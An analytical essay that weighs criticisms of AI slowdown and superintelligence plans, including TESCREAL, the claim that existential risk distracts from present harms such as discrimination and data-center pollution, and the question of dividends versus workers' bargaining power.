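In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (Asterisk magazine, 2024), Brennan agrees that the acronym describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that humanity's successors should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would strike a medieval peasant more than their quarrels. But people can share these background assumptions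 without holding every belief in the bundle. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan mainly replies that the dispute is about facts. People who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades and think the danger is considerable, so they don't need astronomical numbers to justify their concern. When longtermist philosophers discuss tiny chances of enormous losses, they generally treat the result as a paradox to solve. Large funders in the movement also divide their money between present and future people. And longtermism can raise the priority of ordinary causes. The philosopher Toby Ord gives climate change a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, which would justify much more drastic action on emissions if future people counted in full.

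Gebru, by contrast, recalls that more than ten years before the Truthdig event, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because there would be so many people in the future. One conversation doesn't show how common this reasoning was, but Brennan's claim that no significant number of people think this way also rests on personal knowledge of the community rather than a survey.

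Brennan does not answer the claim about eugenics. The essay ends by attacking Torres's own politics as a rejection of technological progress that would leave premature babies without incubators. Torres may well be wrong about progress, but that would not refute their criticism of longtermism. *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, repeats the thesis and adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the ancestry.

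Grba's criticism in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) is easier to test against the plans. In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risk broadly enough to include failing to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. Grba points out that this puts a fair and sustainable society that stopped advancing technologically in the same category as nuclear holocaust. Someone using that definition could call the refusal to build superintelligence a catastrophe in itself.

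### What can a history of ideas show?

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concepts of correlation and regression. Researchers now use both to detect racial discrimination by algorithms, and the link to Galton does not make their results less accurate.

A belief's origin counts against it when people have no other reason for holding it. If planners expected superintelligence only because their friends had hoped for it since the 1990s, Gebru and Torres would have given good grounds for doubting them. But outsiders can check how long a task today's models can complete, or whether an AI agent attacked a computer system, without sharing those hopes. Gebru and Torres also argue that the ideologies drive the race even though many people in it do not hold them. Their history shows that believers founded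 or funded some of the leading companies. That history is weaker evidence about why the race continues, because ordinary investors now have their own reasons to fund it.

History is better evidence of who helped form a view. Torres left the longtermist movement partly because its picture of the future seemed impoverished compared with the work of scholars who were not white men. Gebru asks why the alternative to longtermism must come from Western philosophy, when many peoples have long traditions of protecting nature for later generations. Torres still cares about climate change and nuclear waste storage but rejects the further idea that humanity ought to fill the universe with as many people as possible.

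Plan A gives some support to this worry. AI Futures Project says the plan draws on conversations with experts at American AI companies, experience at OpenAI, tabletop exercises, and discussions with policymakers and specialists in national security and AI policy. The list does not include unions, rights groups or data workers. These groups might have asked questions that the authors did not, such as what sort of life people would want after losing their jobs, though their absence does not make any particular proposal wrong. Even Brennan would like to hear more from "people who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

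### Which arguments need future people?

Most of the planners' reasons concern people now alive. Plan A expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and says the situation "could easily get us all killed". It also warns that a handful of people, or a single person, could end up ruling the world. Neither fear depends on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a failure to advance technologically or to leave Earth. Rodriguez and Cox add that Kokotajlo wants the delay partly to spread AI's benefits. Lifland quotes Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. OpenAI's wealth fund and shorter working week are for today's workers and their children. MacAskill and Moorhouse's warnings about autocracy and new weapons would also apply if only people now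 alive mattered.

Plan A's ten-year delay is a harder case, because people would also die during the wait, about 600 million between 2030 and 2040 at the current rate. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence in 2030 would have saved them all, the delay is worth it to people now alive only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about seven percentage points. Kokotajlo would probably say it does, since he thinks the risk is roughly 15 percent even with Plan A, and presumably much higher without it. Fewer than 600 million people would also die during the wait, because in the scenario less powerful AIs cure various diseases in that time. But somebody who put the total risk at 2 percent and accepted the extreme assumption should oppose the delay, unless they also counted future people.

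In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is willing to wait much longer. He writes that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, people should give them that long. He adds that medicine will have "probably conquered aging by this point anyway". Without that assumption, few adults alive today would live to see the benefit, and the case for waiting would rest largely on the benefit to later generations.

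Arguments about settling space depend most on the far future. Alexander reports that Plan A's authors moved this material out of the main text because they feared that discussing what kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. It is now in an epilogue and a supplement. Critics of TESCREAL could fairly say that the authors kept the cosmic vision and made it less conspicuous. But a government could adopt the chip controls, the audits and the citizen's dividend without taking a position on settling space.

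Even so, decisions about space could affect people alive today. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from MacAskill's research group, Forethought, warns that one country or company could seize unclaimed resources within the solar system and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. That would endanger everyone on Earth at the time. The version on Forethought's site also acknowledges that some of the proposals may not be good from a short-term perspective. One of these is to delay decisions about space, so that the first people able to make them do not bind everyone who comes later.

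*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to Plan A's epilogue on behalf of people alive today. In the epilogue, people receive claims on distant resources and can sell them, so those who were rich when AGI arrived end up owning much of the universe. If people can live as long as their energy lasts, the critic argues, someone with one galaxy will die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. The critic also fears that people who expect ownership to freeze will grab what they can now and resist any safety measure that delays their gains. The first argument assumes almost unlimited lifespans, but the second requires only that people believe ownership will freeze. *Carving Up the Future* notes that such divisions can happen quickly. Spain and Portugal agreed to split the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, when Europeans had barely seen the land.

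The objection to longtermism therefore applies to the parts of the plans that concern the distant future, and to any claim that preventing extinction outranks every other duty. It does not undermine the core proposals for anyone who thinks the danger to living people is considerable, and anyone who doubts that danger has to dispute the evidence for it. *AI 2040 Plan A* does not settle how much future people should count, and would leave such questions largely to AIs. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the plan, one of its authors says that AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, but concedes that making them so competent may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

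## Do the plans neglect harms that AI is already doing?

AI already causes harms such as discrimination, surveillance, unsafe work and local pollution. O'Sullivan mentions Amazon's warehouse workers, whose movements an algorithm dictates. He also mentions Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company releases 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde.

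Critics say that the plans leave out harms AI is already doing, and that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from those harms. These complaints need separate answers, because a plan can omit a harm without distracting anyone from it.

### What do the plans leave out?

Müller and Spielkamp complain in one place that MacAskill and Moorhouse "do not mention the environment" in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". In another, they make the narrower claim that the paper never mentions the damage done by heavy energy use in the race to AGI.

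The broad form of the criticism is false. Besides the warnings about industrial growth and waste heat, MacAskill and Moorhouse list environmental damage among the harms that came with the last century's inventions. They also worry that countries willing to ignore environmental rules will grow faster than those that follow them.

The narrow form of the criticism is true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* repeatedly discusses electricity, but as a limit on growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow roughly 10,000-fold before they run into power shortages and other constraints. They don't discuss who lives next to the power plants or whose electricity bills rise. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts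 for only part of that consumption but much of its growth.

The omission looks like a gap by the paper's own standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for challenges that come too early for superintelligence to help. Pollution from data centers is almost by definition such a challenge, because companies are building the data centers to reach superintelligence. Müller and Spielkamp quote one technology executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AI's benefits for the climate alone will far outweigh the energy it uses. They ask what happens if the promised breakthroughs come late, or if they solve the energy problem but not the shortage of water near a data center. MacAskill and Moorhouse can hardly give the same answer as Hassabis, because their paper argues against leaving every problem to future AI.

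They can reply that they wrote about "grand challenges", meaning developments that could significantly change how well life goes now and in the future. Air pollution in one part of Memphis matters to the people who live there, but it probably doesn't fit that description.

One of their own proposals weakens this reply. They want data centers spread across democratic countries so that no single state controls them all, but people in a democracy can object to a data center near them. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* (2026), a blog post by a career-long AI worker who supports the technology, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $162 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and June 2025. It also reports that in the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills on data centers, and that legislators in at least twelve states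 proposed a moratorium on building them. A plan that relies on democracies to host data centers needs some way to deal with the damage that leads residents to refuse them. Their paper lacks one, which is a real gap but a small one, since the paper is mostly about other things.

Vijay Kishor Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui, two Indian legal scholars writing in The Wire in 2026, give a longer list of omissions in OpenAI's industrial policy paper. They say it contains nothing about military uses of AI, AI's cognitive effects on users, or the creators whose work went into the training data. They say it also leaves out the Global South, where data centers affect poorer communities and data workers suffer psychological harm. In their view, the paper omits bias, discrimination, fairness and algorithmic harm, and "largely focuses on hypotheticals".

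Much of this list is right, though some items need qualifying. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's summary of the paper, has no heading on military use, copyright or discrimination.

The summary mentions fairness as one reason to give workers formal input into how their employers use AI. This covers only existing employees, so it would not help applicants whom an AI system rejects. The summary also proposes clear legal and technical limits on how governments use AI, which could cover policing, surveillance and warfare, but it names none of these. The proposed system for reporting AI failures to the authorities might also catch discriminatory models, if discrimination counted as a failure.

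*No "New Deal"* quotes a sentence in which OpenAI says data centers should "pay their own way on energy" so that households don't subsidize them, and should bring local jobs and tax revenue. The author says that OpenAI has nothing more to offer the people fighting data centers across the United States. Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a mechanism for making data centers pay, which requires any that uses 25 megawatts or more to cover the extra generating capacity it needs. OpenAI could voluntarily accept such terms wherever it operates, as the blog post suggests.

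The complaint about cognitive effects is weaker. Tiwari and Siddiqui call these effects "widely documented", but the research is new. In the best-known experiment, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025, 54 people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT while sensors recorded their brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. That is a reason for more research, but it is little evidence about the effects of years of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also has a section on the safety of young people, so the omission in one paper doesn't represent the company's whole position.

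The paper proposes benefits that follow workers from job to job and a safety net that pays out quickly. Both would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so the paper also doesn't deal mainly in hypotheticals.

That safety net also best illustrates why the silence on discrimination matters. OpenAI wants support to expand automatically when job losses pass a set threshold, so agencies would have to process many claims quickly. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help decide which childcare benefit claims were suspicious, and the algorithm treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and drove many of them into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A large, fast benefits system needs a safeguard against this. OpenAI's general limits on government use might supply one, but the summary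 doesn't connect those limits to the safety net.

Copyright is a different kind of omission, because more detail in OpenAI's paper would not settle who is owed what. The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. One could regard that as fair payment for models trained on everybody's writing. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator will probably disagree, and want payment for her own pictures rather than an equal share of a national fund.

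The table compares the two documents that critics have accused of specific omissions. "Mechanism" means any proposal for dealing with the harm, even a sketchy one.

| Present harm | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | OpenAI's industrial policy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers' pollution and energy use | Absent as a harm | Mentioned, without a mechanism |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent, apart from fairness at work |
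| Military use | Mentioned, mostly as future drone armies | Absent, unless limits on government use cover it |
| Surveillance | Mentioned as already happening, without a mechanism | Mechanism in outline, if limits on government use cover it |
| Effects on users' thinking | Mechanism in outline: standards against models that flatter their users | Absent, according to The Wire |
| Use of creators' work | Absent | Absent, according to The Wire |
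| Harm to data workers | Absent | Absent, according to The Wire |

Plan A and Amodei's essays are mainly about keeping control of the most capable models, and their main measures would do little about most of these harms. A ceiling on capabilities, for example, has no effect on a landlord who screens tenants with a model far below the ceiling. Plan A makes present harms more important, because it adds ten years in which people live with AI that is powerful but not superintelligent. Without regulation, the harms that ordinary AI does to job applicants, prisoners and people near power plants would continue for those ten years.

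Amodei leaves more room for others to act, because his federal rules would not override stricter state laws or block lawsuits. His embedded evaluators could also test models for discrimination with little extra effort, since they would already have the access that outside bias auditors usually lack.

The charge of omission is therefore mostly accurate, and it counts most against OpenAI, because the company says it wants advanced AI to benefit everyone, and that includes people whom a biased system turns down. MacAskill and Moorhouse promised something narrower. Supporters of the slowdown plans could reply that a treaty on computer chips is the wrong place for a law on tenant screening, much as nobody expects a nuclear arms treaty to regulate hospital X-rays. That reply works as long as someone else is writing the law on tenant screening, and the argument about distraction bears on whether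 anyone is.

### How is existential risk supposed to distract people?

In their short essay *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and three other bioethicists fear that many people reason, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They write that catastrophe "sells too well", so misinformation and threats to privacy seem trivial next to the end of humanity. O'Sullivan makes a similar claim about governments, which he says are designing rules for imaginary future systems while protections for workers fall behind.

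Critics have made this argument mostly in newspapers and on blogs. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, thought it deserved more careful treatment than it had received from academics, and reconstructed it along with two other popular objections. Written out in full, the argument needs something like these steps:

1. AI is seriously harming people now.
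2. The attention and money available for dealing with AI's risks are limited.
3. Talk of existential risk uses up some of both.
4. Without that talk, more of the attention and money would go to present harms.
5. Present harms deserve them more.
6. So people should talk less about existential risk.

Few planners would deny that AI is harming people now or that funding is limited. Critics usually assert without evidence that the attention and money given to superintelligence would otherwise go to present harms. Jecker and colleagues, for instance, point out that many longtermists treat the study of AI as a priority. This shows where some money goes, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to people who study bias.

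Fear of extinction could even increase the attention paid to present harms. It may lead legislators to consider AI when they would otherwise have ignored it, and someone can then tell them about tenant screening. Total attention to AI would grow, so present harms may get a smaller share of it but more overall.

The claim that present harms deserve more attention is a judgment that depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will easily accept it. Kokotajlo, who thinks the risk is considerable even under his own plan, could make the reverse argument that talk of bias distracts from the danger of everyone dying. The distraction argument therefore can't show that existential risk is small, because it depends on that assumption. Nor does it show that the danger is unreal, since a real danger can also distract people from other problems.

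Müller and Spielkamp make a version of this critique that avoids some of these problems. They accept that work on long-term safety and work on present accountability could inform each other. They blame the neglect of present harms on longtermist arithmetic, which puts existential risk first whatever the facts about those harms. But most of the plans' core proposals don't depend on that arithmetic.

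### Do attention and money really shift?

The best direct test concerns the general public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their methods in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its current harms or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

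The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. With a sample of this size, the study would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

The experiments are limited because they measured worry, which isn't scarce in the way money is. A person can easily become more anxious about one thing without becoming less anxious about another, but a committee chair with one free afternoon for a hearing has to choose a topic. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is little exposure compared with years of films, podcasts and speeches by technology executives. The results are strong evidence against the idea that frightening stories make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but they reveal much less about legislators and funders,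 whom O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch mainly have in mind.

AlgorithmWatch's evidence about funders is mainly Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety, which is a running total, not an annual budget. Müller and Spielkamp also cite OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems and Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and charities fund together. These examples show that safety research has rich supporters. Showing that it takes money from work on present harms would require knowing what the donors would have funded otherwise. Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its other large causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals. Without an interest in superintelligence, it would more likely have spent the money on preventing malaria than on auditing hiring software.

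Funding for work on present harms also grew while existential risk was in the news. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025, a similar group promised $500 million over five years. The money also covers much besides research on harm, and the sums might have been larger if no one had heard of superintelligence, but the field doesn't appear to be losing donors.

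Government spending is a better place to look for evidence of distraction, because governments often do choose between funding one body and another. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The country's equality regulator, which would handle much of the discrimination that AI causes, had a budget of about £17 million a year. A critic could fairly use this contrast to show which dangers ministers take seriously. But the regulator's budget had been frozen at that level since 2016, long before ministers began to talk about extinction, so fear of AI can't have caused the freeze.

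AlgorithmWatch also makes a narrower claim that seems more likely to be true. Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk takes up so much of the money for alignment research that alignment researchers may neglect nearer dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. The two subjects compete directly for funds, because the same people could study either one and the same grant committee decides which to pay for.

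O'Sullivan also worries that young researchers are choosing to work on superintelligence over present harms because that is where the money and prestige are. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) has the most relevant data, although it studies collaboration, not careers. They examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted work on deception, very capable systems and existential risk as safety, and work on present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies build AI as ethics. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two.

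The 80 percent figure is more striking if the two fields are similar in size. If people picked co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within a field if the fields were equally large, and 82 percent would if one were nine times as large as the other. It is more worrying that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. Roytburg and Miller found that removing a few of them from the network made the separation much sharper.

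However, the separation between the two fields doesn't show that one is distracting from the other, since both can grow while ignoring each other. To test O'Sullivan's claim, someone would have to follow individual researchers and see whether those who once studied bias have moved to superintelligence. The study does suggest a practical problem. If the evaluators who will work inside AI companies have rarely worked with anyone who studies discrimination, they may not think to test for it, even when they have all the access they need.

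### What did lawmakers do?

O'Sullivan says that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union "clusters around future, speculative systems". He bases this on an American executive order, a British taskforce and the EU's AI Act, but the texts support it only in part.

O'Sullivan acknowledges that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covers civil rights and labor, but says that its most forceful obligations fall on companies that train very large models. That is correct as far as companies are concerned. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. O'Sullivan also says that companies had to show that their models stayed within specified safety limits, but the order set no such limits. It required companies to report the results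 of their safety tests and what they had done about them.

He also overlooks the order's obligations on government. It directed federal agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors. Rules that followed in March 2024 required agencies to check any AI system that affected people's rights, including for discrimination, and to stop using it by December if it didn't meet the standard. For someone wronged by a federal agency's algorithm, this was at least as forceful as a reporting duty for companies. O'Sullivan describes the order in the present tense, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, eleven months before the essay appeared. The revocation ended both the reporting duty and the order's civil rights provisions.

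The AI Act fits O'Sullivan's account least well, and he concedes that it does attempt to regulate present harms. It bans some existing practices, such as social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions. Most of its detailed rules cover systems already used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The chapter on general-purpose models takes up six of the Act's 113 articles. Even there, the legal definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to fundamental rights, so it covers present as well as future harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the Act as concerned with present harms rather than speculative ones, which is closer to the text than O'Sullivan's account but omits the chapter on general-purpose models.

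O'Sullivan has a better case in Britain, and a later decision makes it stronger than he suggests. When the government turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. A public institution with limited staff had explicitly dropped a present harm and kept the extreme risks. But it also took on two other present harms, fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers justified the change in terms of national security and crime, so fear of superintelligence was probably not the main reason.

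AlgorithmWatch offers an example from the United States Senate. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence. The placement does show access, but the agenda that followed is poor evidence that the senators were distracted from existing harms. Of the nine forums they held in late 2023, one covered long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

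State legislation from the same period also suggests that concern about existential risk was not crowding out other concerns about AI. In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models.

Since then, governments have moved to delay protections against present harms. Colorado postponed its law in 2025, before it took effect. In November of that year the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had started to apply in August. The pressure for delay came largely from businesses that objected to the cost or said they needed more time, and the Commission also said the necessary technical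 standards weren't ready. Arguments about extinction weren't necessary in either debate, though a critic could see a pattern in rules for frontier models going ahead while rules for hiring and lending wait.

There is therefore little evidence that distraction generally explains why governments do too little about present harms, and commercial pressure explains the recent setbacks better. Distraction remains plausible where one budget or team has to cover both kinds of risk, as with Britain's institute or a grant committee for alignment research. Those cases are also the easiest to check. Researchers could count the institute's staff and projects before and after February 2025 to see whether existential risk is crowding out work on bias.

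## Do the plans offer workers power, or only income?

The planners discuss one harm to workers at length, job loss, and mostly answer it with money. Unions want money too, but they also want a say in whether and how employers use AI. They fear that workers would get a government check instead.

### What would workers get?

OpenAI's main offer is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Noema editor Gardels points out that OpenAI leaves open how the fund would be financed. Sam Altman has suggested elsewhere that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value.

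OpenAI would also move taxes from labor to capital. Payroll taxes bring in less when AI takes over paid work, so the company suggests relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains. According to Particle News, it also raises the possibility of taxing automated labor to keep programs such as Social Security funded. The four-day week it wants to test would be 32 hours. The safety net that expands automatically with job losses would include wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paying one.

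The least developed proposal, "worker voice", would give workers formal input into how employers use AI. Soribel Feliz told Fortune that this language could have come from a UNESCO or OECD policy report, and that she had heard it all in the Senate's AI forums.

On work, the document to set beside Amodei's essays is the *Economic Policy Framework* that his company, Anthropic (2026), published in June. It sorts possible responses by the American unemployment rate:

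- At about 5 percent, every American would start to get a capital account, an investment account that might hold shares in AI companies. Wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that retrain and keep their workers would help people whose jobs change.
- At about 10 percent, unemployment insurance would last longer, and people who had used it up would get monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules on how fast firms may replace workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm.
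- Above historical peaks, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use might pay for a basic income, or workers might get part ownership of AI companies. Anthropic calls these candidates for research and does not yet recommend any of them.

Plan A assumes by far the greatest loss of jobs, with 8 percent of Americans still in paid work in the later 2030s, compared with about 60 percent of adults today. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents running nonstop at 20 times human speed in 2033. That is like adding 1.2 billion round-the-clock workers to an American labor force of about 170 million.

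In Plan A, the government charges fees for permits to run computing power and robots, and pays most of the money to American adults as the citizen's dividend. Adults in most other countries get a much smaller sum. AI Futures Project distinguishes the policies in the scenario, which it recommends, from their effects, which it predicts. The dividend is therefore a recommendation, while the 8 percent is a forecast of what would happen if governments followed the plan.

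### How large is the dividend?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033. For 340 million Americans, that is $8.5 trillion a year, more than today's federal budget and over a quarter of the country's current output of about $31 trillion. By 2035 the dividend reaches $1.6 million per person, or $544 trillion a year, which is more than four times what the world now produces.

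Benzinga gives different figures, also from Plan A. Alexander may have worked from another draft.

| Account of Plan A | First payment | Yearly cost | Payment in 2035 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 340 million people | $25,000 (2033) | $8.5 trillion | $1.6 million | $544 trillion |
| Benzinga, about 270 million adults | $45,000 (2032) | $12 trillion | $1 million | $270 trillion |

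Only extraordinary growth could pay for either version. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts growth at about 85 percent by 2032–33, after which countries cap it at one doubling a year by limiting computing power. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year on average. The American economy has mostly grown by 2 to 3 percent a year in recent decades.

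Even growth like that may not cover the dividend. On Alexander's figures, the payment rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold, so the dividend's share of the economy would have to rise 16-fold. On Benzinga's figures, the share would rise less, but it would still nearly triple in three years.

One possible explanation is that Plan A adjusts its dollar amounts for extreme deflation. If robots can build an apartment for a hundredth of today's price, a modest sum will buy what takes a fortune now. The $1.6 million is better read as a prediction that everybody will be very rich than as an amount a treasury could budget for.

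Economists disagree about whether such growth is likely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but call economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable guess. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year. Both could be right, because Binder describes what an economy could do once robots run it, while Moll and Imas forecast the years before that.

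If Moll and Imas are right, even Plan A's first payment would be hard to afford. At 5 percent growth, the American economy would reach about $44 trillion in 2033, about $8 trillion more than at 2 percent. A dividend of $25,000 per person would use up all of that gain. But most people would probably still have jobs in such an economy, so they would have less need for a dividend.

Anthropic's economists have modeled a case in between. In their extreme scenario for 2030, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the share that goes to workers falls from 60 to 45 percent. Because the economy is larger, workers as a group still earn about as much as they would without AI.

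That is a useful correction to the idea that a falling labor share must make workers poorer, but some workers can lose a lot even when workers' total income stays the same. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* adds that nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job in this scenario. Income from capital rises by about 80 percent. Taxing some of that gain could easily compensate the people who lost their jobs, but it would be harder to offset the influence that owners gain when their income nearly doubles and everyone else's total stays the same.

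### What do unions ask for?

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 American unions that represent 15 million workers. The principles in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begin with collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of all the workers it represents. The federation wants employers to negotiate before they introduce new technology, and to give proper notice if it will eliminate jobs. It also wants ordinary Americans to shape "how, when and if new technology is deployed", and "if" implies that they could refuse it.

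Several of the principles would limit automated management. Employers would need workers' consent before collecting data about them. A person would review any automated decision about hiring, firing, pay, discipline or schedules, and workers could appeal. A nurse who thought an AI system was wrong about a patient could overrule it without fear of punishment. Public agencies would have to negotiate with their staff and unions before adopting AI tools that affect their work.

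The AFL-CIO also wants workers to have input into research and development, but it would require this only where taxpayers fund the research. Private investors pay for most of the work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the requirement would hardly affect the development of superintelligence.

For private companies, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, relies on persuasion. Interviewed in *Labor's new pitch* (Brady, 2026), she urges companies to "get workers in the lab" and cites the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft as an example. The partnership dates from December 2023 and covers areas such as training and policies for responsible AI. Shuler wishes more chief executives would do the same, which suggests that few have.

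Shuler is skeptical of the sort of public ownership that OpenAI proposes. In June 2026, Semafor asked her about President Trump's idea that AI companies should give the government shares and let the public have the returns. She replied that Trump's schemes of this kind "seem to never manifest", and that public stakes had not "necessarily been our vision" of an economy that works for workers. She agreed when the interviewer suggested that she cared less about the returns than about how companies create them.

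Shuler was not rejecting wealth funds in general. She said the AFL-CIO hadn't taken a position when Trump tried the same thing in other industries, and some of her doubts were about Trump. She might respond differently to a fund that Congress set up under independent trustees.

The AFL-CIO has also surveyed more than 1,200 workers. According to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, 95 percent said employers should not use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. A union federation's own survey may not represent all workers, but majorities this large would probably hold in a better sample. Both answers are about how managers should treat employees, so they don't show whether workers would give up some control over AI for a large enough dividend.

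Unions and planners agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* notes that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), has long wanted a 32-hour week, and OpenAI now recommends testing one. The AFL-CIO asks for retraining and income support for displaced workers, much as Anthropic does. Unions also want the means to enforce such promises.

### Can a payment replace the power to strike?

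Employers pay wages because they need the work. If enough employees stop working at once, the employer loses money and may accept rules it dislikes to get them back. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts in their place. People who live on a dividend have no work to withhold. A law requires the government to pay them, and a later law could cut the payment or attach conditions.

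The same argument applies to governments, which need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. If AI and robots did all of this, a government could ignore the public with less risk. Daniel Kokotajlo accepts this point. The 80,000 Hours summary lists mass job loss among his five major problems because people would lose economic and political power along with their jobs, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

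Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, shows that a government can cut such payments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut the payment to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. By 2025 the payment was down to $1,000, its lowest value ever after adjusting for inflation. Residents had no equivalent of a strike, but they could vote. In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. He could not get the legislature to pay the full amount every year, but no one has managed to abolish the dividend.

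Like people living on a dividend, retired Americans can't strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that they have no contractual right to Social Security. Yet Congress has rarely cut their benefits, because older people vote in large numbers. Voting can therefore protect an income even when its recipients can't strike. Losing the ability to withhold work does remove a source of power, but it leaves a dividend insecure only if elections also stop working.

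No rich democracy has ever stopped needing most of its people's work, so it is hard to test whether citizens would keep their political power if that happened. Oil states are the nearest comparison. Several Gulf monarchies rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, pay their citizens generously and give them little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. These few cases suggest that people should secure their political rights before the wealth arrives.

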